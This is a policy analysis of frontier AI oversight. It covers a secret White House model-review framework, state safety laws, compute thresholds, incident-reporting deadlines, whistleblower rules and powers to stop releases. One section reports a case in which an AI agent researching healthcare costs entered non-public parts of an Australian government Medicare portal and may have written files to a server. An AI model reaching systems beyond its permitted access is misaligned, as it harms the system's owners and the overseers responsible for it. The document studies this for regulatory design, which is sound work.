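Officials completed the framework by the August 1 deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House went through it with technology companies on August 4. Those that attended agreed to the arrangement, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

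Most of what the public knows about the government's framework for reviewing models before release comes from people briefed on it at meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. The government would limit which employees can use a model during the review, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who has access. Officials from several offices would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public one, which is good testing practice.

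The framework exempts open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption looks riskier than it did in August, when open models were well behind the best closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched a closed model from June in AISI's tests. The US government has little control over when a Chinese company releases a model, and it can test published weights without anyone's permission. But a review before release is more valuable for American open-weight models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. According to Axios, the framework explicitly avoids restricting open models "once they've been released", which would leave room for a voluntary test beforehand.

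The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to get the framework released under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get access, without oversight from Congress. That overstates the order's formal power, since developers can refuse to take part. But a company that sells to the government or fears retaliation may not feel free to refuse. The group alleges that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies for limiting how customers may use their technology.

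More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right then asked the White House to release the framework. In a letter first obtained by Semafor, they said the government had a "fundamental responsibility" to share how it reviews frontier models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, emphasizes the effect on competition, because officials had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview. Many of those companies are too far behind the frontier for the framework to cover them yet. The disadvantage is greatest for companies about to catch up, because they can't plan for a review whose conditions only their rivals have read.

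CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. On October 30 the government refused to release it, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, and said it could not release even parts of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is a seven-page document dated July 31, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". As of November 6, the framework was still secret and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

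Another 28 records are messages to AI companies listing trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is from June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials seem to have started approving partners before they finished the rules.

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark's tasks secret. A developer could train a model on published tasks, and a foreign agency could learn from them which attacks worry the NSA most. These reasons apply much less to the review procedure. The administration could publish who decides, how long each step takes, how a developer can contest a designation and what happens to the model afterwards, without revealing any tasks. Until it does, a state legislature can't judge whether a federal review is thorough enough to count toward the state's own requirements.

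### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it. If the standard is wrong, nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to notice. The director could set the threshold so high that dangerous models go unreviewed, or so low that testers waste time on harmless ones.

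The order softens this a little, since the Treasury and CISA help design the process and the director has to consult other officials before making the determination. But all these officials and agencies are part of the same administration. The NSA may also have mixed motives, because it collects foreign intelligence partly by breaking into computers and can use a model that finds new flaws. A presidential memorandum signed three days after the order directs security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, so the government is reviewing models that it is also eager to buy.

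The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The government pays these centers to do long-term research. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers' money, and they already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal follows the government's approval process for cloud computing services, in which an outside assessor examines a service and an agency decides whether to authorize it.

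The additional review would take time and money, but the Federation of American Scientists considers this manageable because the centers already work under government contracts. The proposal would probably catch technical errors, but it would do less to guard against the NSA's own interests, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. Letting the assessors report disagreements directly to the congressional intelligence committees would make them more independent without disclosing secrets to the public.

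The same approach could work for biology, which the order leaves out. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers ran a pilot study of AI uplift, is also a federally funded center, though the Energy Department sponsors it. Unlike most private evaluators, it can handle classified information about weapons programs.

The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners based on the functions they perform. This is probably the easiest improvement to make. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* points out that the agencies that review the models also help choose the partners. The government says it drew its partner lists from companies' confidential customer lists. If so, a rural hospital's chance of early access may depend on whether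 it already buys from one of those companies. Criteria based on function would favor organizations whose failure would hurt the most people.

### Building the capacity to verify

Unlike Washington, California has a public law but few people who can check what developers tell the state. In their November 2026 study of California's "trust but verify" approach, Singer, Bateman and colleagues conclude that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", the people and organizations able to verify those claims.

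That conclusion is right, and it applies to New York too. Both states removed compulsory evaluation from their bills, so evaluators there get only the work that developers choose to give them. Few firms will invest in a secure laboratory or a new cyber range on that basis. A legislature that waits for enough evaluators before requiring evaluation may wait a long time. Illinois has the better approach, because a duty with a fixed start date gives evaluators a reason and time to hire.

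The careers of the study's contributors show how small the pool of experts is. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' confidential risk summaries. An adviser to the study is now at OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to embarrass it. States could pay technical staff closer to market rates and require a waiting period before an evaluator takes a job with a company it has recently tested.

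Developers' control over evaluators' income is easier to fix. A regulator could charge developers a fee, keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign one to each model. The evaluator would have no financial reason to please the company it was testing. If ten large developers each released four models a year and a thorough evaluation cost $1 million, the program would cost $40 million a year, or $4 million per developer. That is 0.8 percent of revenue for a company just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, and a negligible share for the leading ones. Contracts should also let evaluators publish their conclusions after removing hazardous details, and give them access to records of tests the developer abandoned.

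Singer and colleagues warn that California will also have to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research. A check at public release would come too late for this. If a model does a large share of a company's research, the evaluator should start before the company uses it extensively internally. The state laws already require the developer to review its own assessments at that point.

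While evaluators remain scarce, a regulator should assign them first to models that developers say are below a threshold, because a wrong claim leaves a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. If a developer has already declared its model dangerous, evaluators have less need to measure the capability again, and their time is better spent trying to get past the safeguards.

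## Who is bound, how the duties are enforced and when release can be blocked

A duty to test and publish applies only to developers that meet the law's definition, which most legislators have based on the amount of computation used in training. Computation is a crude measure of danger, but a developer knows the amount before training starts because it has to pay for the chips, while nobody knows what a model can do until it exists.

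### Counting computation

California, New York and Illinois cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation). The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm, above 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth as much. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token of training text, about two to make a prediction and four to adjust the model afterwards. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, that gives:

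6 × 400 billion × 40 trillion = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model is far above the EU's threshold and 4 percent below California's. But California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the first training run. If later training adds 10 percent, the total reaches 1.056 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the model becomes a frontier model, possibly months after its release. The developer therefore has to keep a running total. Counting later training is sensible, because otherwise a company could stop its first run just below the threshold and do the rest in a second stage. It also matters for cyber risk, since Moonshot traced part of its model's hacking ability to tasks in later training.

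Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the calculation of training compute. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same 40 trillion tokens, about an eighth of California's threshold. Outsiders can't check this figure unless the developer discloses the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, so a regulator should be able to demand both.

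### Revenue and designation

The three state laws reserve their heaviest duties, including the preparedness plan, for developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This spares start-ups, but revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a developer's models are. A laboratory funded by investors could spend billions and have the most capable model in the world without selling anything. SB 53 would require it to report serious incidents and publish a limited transparency report when it releases a model, but not to produce a preparedness plan or summaries of risk from internal use, even though internal use may be the source of its danger.

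Enforcement is even weaker against smaller frontier developers. The penalty clauses in the California and New York acts apply only to large developers, so neither act sets a fine for a smaller one that ignores its duties. This looks like an oversight, which a drafter could correct by deleting the word "large" from the penalty clause.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, sets its upper tiers by both revenue and spending. The middle tier covers frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. The top tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Because a developer must meet both conditions, a laboratory with no revenue falls outside these tiers however much it spends. Requiring either condition instead would cover such a laboratory once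 it met the spending threshold.

Four invented developers show how differently the rules apply:

| Developer | State laws | EU | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $20 billion yearly revenue, $15 billion spent over three years | All duties | Covered | Top tier |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $100 million yearly revenue, $3 billion spent | Basic duties, no fine | Covered | Middle tier |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, no revenue, $5 billion spent | Basic duties, no fine | Covered if it offers the model in the EU | Bottom tier |
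| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $2 billion yearly revenue | None | Covered | None |

Officials can also designate models individually. The European Commission may designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its abilities or reach match those of models above that threshold. Executive Order 14409 relies entirely on designation. Designation tracks danger better than computation does, but developers can't plan for it, especially when the criteria are secret. A sound law would use computation as the automatic trigger and keep designation, under published criteria, for models that turn out more capable than their size suggests.

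### Efficient models, foreign developers and open weights

If researchers halve the computation needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 7.5 × 10²⁵ in two years. It will then fall outside the state laws but be just as dangerous. A company can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs and get much of the ability for a fraction of the computation.

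The California legislature's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. From January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, though only the legislature can adopt them. The FRONTIER Act's approach is worse. It lets federal officials raise the thresholds by regulation, which would exempt companies whose large models prove harmless, but doesn't let them lower the thresholds to cover a small model that proves dangerous.

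New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, according to the New York State Senate text. It therefore covers a Chinese company that sells model access to New Yorkers, but collecting a penalty would be harder if the company has no office or assets in the United States. New York requires large developers to file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and the regulator can charge $1,000 for each day without one. The EU requires foreign developers to appoint a representative inside the EU, which at least gives officials a local contact. Enforcement would probably work better through American companies that host foreign models. A law could bar them from offering a covered model until its developer has published the required documents.

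For open-weight models, nearly all the useful duties come before release. SB 53 treats making a model available for "modification, copying" as deployment, so publishing the weights triggers a transparency report. After release, the developer can't see what people do with their copies and may never learn of an incident. If it were ordered to withdraw the model, people could keep using the copies they had already downloaded.

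### Four sets of enforcement rules

The Illinois entries below follow the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as the state Senate passed it. The EU entries combine the AI Act with its Code of Practice.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; plans and audits January 1, 2028 | Duties August 2, 2025; fines August 2, 2026 |
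| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
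| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblower rules | For some risk staff | None in the act | For some risk staff | EU Whistleblower Directive |
| Express power to stop a release | No | No | No | Yes |

New York and Illinois set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California does, and they also start it at a better point. California's deadline runs from when a company "discovered" the incident, and a company could argue that this happens only when its investigation ends. The deadline in New York and Illinois runs from when the company has a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which is much harder to deny once its engineers have seen the server logs.

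The public will see little of what companies report. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymized totals, beginning in 2027. If there is only one incident that year, readers will learn almost nothing useful from the total.

### The Medicare breach as a test

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI model researching Australian healthcare costs accessed non-public parts of a government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026) says the model reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that neither side has evidence of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said the model wrote files to an internal server, an allegation investigators were still examining in September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian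 Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports access to both public and non-public files, and *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the incident may have compromised three other government systems.

OpenAI says it discovered the incident in mid-August while reviewing past training and test runs. It told the government on September 10 in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). Albanese said this took "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

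Taking August 15 as the date of discovery, the rules would have applied as follows:

| Rule | Would the breach count? | Deadline if it did |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not | August 30 |
| RAISE Act and SB 315, if already in force | Almost certainly not | August 18 |
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | August 20 |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted | Arguably, as loss of control | August 18 |

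The state laws fail because of how they define an incident. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes "death or bodily injury". The other categories require a stolen model that leads to injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. No incident in the published accounts meets these criteria. A California State Assembly analysis records that legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, presumably to spare the Office of Emergency Services trivial reports. The narrowed definition also excludes a model that breaks into a foreign government's server.

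The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for loss of control and theft of the weights, but it doesn't define loss of control. So OpenAI could have argued that it could still switch the model off at any time, and that the model had merely gone too far with its task.

None of these rules would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The reports go to a regulator in California, New York, Illinois, Brussels or Washington, which might pass the news on. Drafters should add a separate duty for a developer to notify the owner of an outside system within 72 hours of reasonably believing that its model entered the system without permission. That duty should apply even if there was no injury, because the owner needs to fix the vulnerability before someone malicious finds it. OpenAI has said that it meant to finish investigating before reporting to the agencies, and has conceded that it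 should have told them sooner what it knew. The state laws already let a company file a short first report and amend it later, and a notice to the owner could work the same way.

Deadlines alone would have saved less time than Albanese's complaint suggests, because OpenAI didn't discover the intrusion until August 15, after 58 of the 84 days had passed. A 72-hour rule would have required a warning by day 61, and a 15-day rule by day 73. To warn any earlier, OpenAI would have had to notice the intrusion while it was happening, so a law should also require developers to monitor agents with internet access. The UK AI Security Institute began monitoring its riskier test runs live after its own incident.

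Some of the delay occurred within the Australian government. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read the email on September 11, told the country's signals intelligence agency on September 15 and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22, according to Bot Mutiny. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes emails and texts showing government delays. A government that demands fast reports should publish a contact address and monitor it around the clock.

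### Penalties and the first alleged breach

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. The penalty itself therefore does little to deter the largest developers, although a finding that a company lied about its safety might drive away customers. The bill originally allowed $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The EU's 3 percent would be $600 million for the same company.

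SB 53 also doesn't make clear how to count violations. A report filed three weeks late could count as one violation or 21. The FRONTIER Act settles this by treating each day as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million a day. If the Medicare breach had counted as an incident under that bill, OpenAI would have been 23 days late by September 10 and could have faced up to $23 million in penalties. Daily penalties suit late reports because they give a company that has missed the deadline a reason to report as soon as possible.

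Only California's law, SB 53, was in force during 2026, and the first public accusation under it came that February. *Fortune* reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own plan required. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyber risk, and the group read the plan as requiring protections against misaligned behavior at that level. OpenAI denied a breach, saying those protections applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, but it acknowledged that the plan's wording was ambiguous.

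The dispute was over what a company had meant by a sentence in its own plan. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project couldn't take the question to court itself. An attorney general who did sue would have to persuade a judge to prefer an outsider's reading of the plan to the developer's. Regulators could avoid some of these disputes by reading each plan when the developer publishes it and asking for clarification before any model is in dispute.

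New York's choice of regulator may help with this. The Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will have an office for the RAISE Act, paid for by large developers. California's Office of Emergency Services exists mainly to respond to disasters. It can receive and review reports, but the attorney general holds the power to sue.

### Employees who report problems

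Employees may be the only people who know that a company abandoned an alarming test. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to address the problem.

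The protections are strong for the people they cover. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Courts can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can award attorney's fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who makes a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

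SB 53's whistleblower chapter covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who sees a suppressed result doesn't qualify, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. Both would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report lawbreaking but is less useful when the conduct is dangerous but legal. In the Medicare case, a safety employee at OpenAI who wanted to warn Australia in August would have had trouble using the new chapter, because the breach was not a catastrophic risk and, since there was no duty to report it, not an obvious violation of SB 53.

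Illinois follows California's model and also lets employees report to its emergency agency. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so staff there must rely on the state's general employment law. A new statute should cover anyone who works on a frontier model or its evaluation, including outside evaluators, and should protect reports of undisclosed incidents as well as catastrophic risks.

### Disclosure alone or a power to stop release

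Suppose a developer publishes an accurate report that its new model gives novices expert help with biological weapons, then releases the model the same day. SB 53 gives California grounds to object only if the release violates the developer's own preparedness plan, in which case the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act does not authorize an order to take the model down, though the attorney general might try to get one under the state's general law on unfair business practices.

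New York's legislature first chose a stronger rule in the original RAISE Act, which would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model it had itself determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" (MultiState, *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. She first signed the act on December 19, 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the rewritten law, without the ban, followed in March.

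Hochul's criticism of the wording was fair. A ban that depends on what a developer "determines" also gives developers a reason to avoid reaching a conclusion. A narrower ban would have solved both problems by prohibiting release when either the model has crossed a threshold in the developer's plan or the developer hasn't finished testing for it, and the safeguards for that threshold aren't working.

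Those who favor only disclosure requirements doubt that officials can judge well when to block a release. Biological tests can't show that a model is safe, so a cautious official could always find a reason to refuse. Blocking a model denies it to defenders as well as attackers, and foreign rivals keep working. A president could also use the power against companies that had displeased the administration, and Protect Democracy's allegation of retaliation gives some basis for that fear.

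The argument for letting a government block releases is that publication works by giving people time to react, which they sometimes don't have. Customers and courts can punish a company for a bad release, but they can't recall open weights or end an epidemic. A company under pressure from investors may also prefer a government order to a voluntary pause, because an order can bind its rivals too.

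Blocking a release is easier to justify for biological risk than for ordinary cybercrime. In the earlier example, a model that doubled the success rate of biological attackers added 10,000 expected deaths a year. Blocking it for 45 days would avoid about 1,230 of them. Even if nine out of ten such orders blocked a harmless model, each order would avoid about 123 expected deaths on average. The model that added $500 million a year in damage from ordinary break-ins would do about $62 million of damage in 45 days, so each order would avoid about $6 million on average if nine out of ten were again mistaken. A developer earning $20 billion a year takes in about $2.5 billion over the same period. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones are similar, the power to block releases should probably be reserved for biology and for cyberattacks that could disable shared systems.

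The proposals differ mostly in who acts first:

| Rule or proposal | When a government could stop a model | Who acts first | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | When the Commission finds it necessary to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The Commission | In force; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act) | When the developer hasn't taken part in federal testing | Energy Department | Introduced September 2025; not enacted |
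| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | When the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | In House committees since July 23, 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | When the government shows a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | A court | Leaked October 16, 2026; part under revision |

The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to join a testing program before deployment, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. It is the hardest of the four to evade because developers couldn't release a model first and dispute the requirement afterward. But it would also delay every covered model to catch the few dangerous ones, which is a serious drawback unless the testing is fast.

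### How a federal stop order would work

Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Obernolte's office calls the bill a national, risk-based framework. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees on July 23, with no later action as of early September.

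The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. It proceeds in stages:

1. The Secretary reaches a preliminary view that there is an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most.
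3. To continue, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and individuals who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Orders would also apply to modified versions of the model and, by default, to later models trained largely on its outputs. Covering internal use is particularly valuable in the case of automated AI research.

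The bill's crucial term, "imminent", is poorly defined. A catastrophic risk is imminent when it is "present or impending", but a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of harm. Read broadly, the definition already covers any model with a dangerous ability and weak safeguards, while a narrow reading would make the government wait until somebody is about to use the model in an attack. The government would probably never find out about a planned biological attack in time. Congress should specify that a risk counts as imminent if a model has crossed a threshold and its safeguards have failed.

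Judicial review is the other weak point, because no court could examine a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until a final order replaced it up to 45 days later. The Secretary would bear the burden of proof at the hearing, but the Secretary or an officer the Secretary picks would also preside. A company a few months ahead of its American rivals could lose much of that lead to a mistaken or vindictive order before a judge saw the evidence.

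Anthropic's draft, as *The Next Web* described it in October, would instead make the government persuade a court before blocking a release. It would also let evaluators work without a license, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Going to court first protects companies from a hostile official, but it suits open-weight releases poorly because anyone could copy the model during the days a judge spends reviewing the evidence. A better compromise would let the Secretary act immediately and require a federal judge to review the order within about a week, while it stays in force.

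The FRONTIER Act would restrain the executive branch in one useful respect, by making its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials couldn't get around the written findings with an informal threat. They could still act on other grounds, such as export controls.

The bill would also require companies in its top tier to retain a licensed outside verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards keep a model's expected benefits above its catastrophic risk. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. But a company wouldn't need a favorable report before releasing a model, so it could launch one the day after a report and sell it for months before the next.

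### Whether Congress should override state laws

Obernolte and Trahan had released a broader discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on June 4. The 269-page draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft's wording could have displaced all three state frontier laws.

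The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower in subject but has no end date. It covers state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still pass laws of general application, protect minors and regulate how people use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. But the Act's text prohibits states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", which would let California argue that its existing obligations are not covered. Congress should clarify the text, or courts will spend years deciding whether the override applies to existing laws.

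The best argument for a single national rule is that model releases cross state lines and the federal government holds the relevant intelligence. Fifty legislatures could each demand a slightly different test, and companies would spend money reconciling them instead of improving safety. So far, though, the states have mostly copied one another. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws as nearly identical and reports that OpenAI has endorsed the pattern as a route to a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and only five senators voted against it, according to the Daily Herald.

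States also acted when Congress didn't, and no federal statute yet requires what the three states require. According to the Springfield Business Journal, Governor JB Pritzker said at the Illinois signing that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation because many were "captive to special interests". That charge is partisan and hard to prove.

On paper, the FRONTIER Act offers a good trade. Its duties are stronger than SB 53's in most respects. It adds yearly audits, daily penalties, a broader definition of incidents and a regulator that receives the unredacted text. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue under the federal law, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold. Their role gives the public some protection if an administration doesn't want to enforce the act.

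The transition is badly designed because the override would apply from the day the president signed the bill, while developers would have a year to publish their federal plans and the government would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. For several months, a company could have no enforceable duty to keep a plan or report an incident. Outside verification could take longer to start, because it becomes compulsory only a year after the government licenses the first verifier able to take on the work. If an administration licensed nobody, verification would never become compulsory, and the override would still keep Illinois from requiring its own audits.

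Congress could fix this by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty is in operation. The states' laws already include a version of this idea. California and New York can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as their own, and Illinois would accept a federal scheme that also includes equivalent audits.
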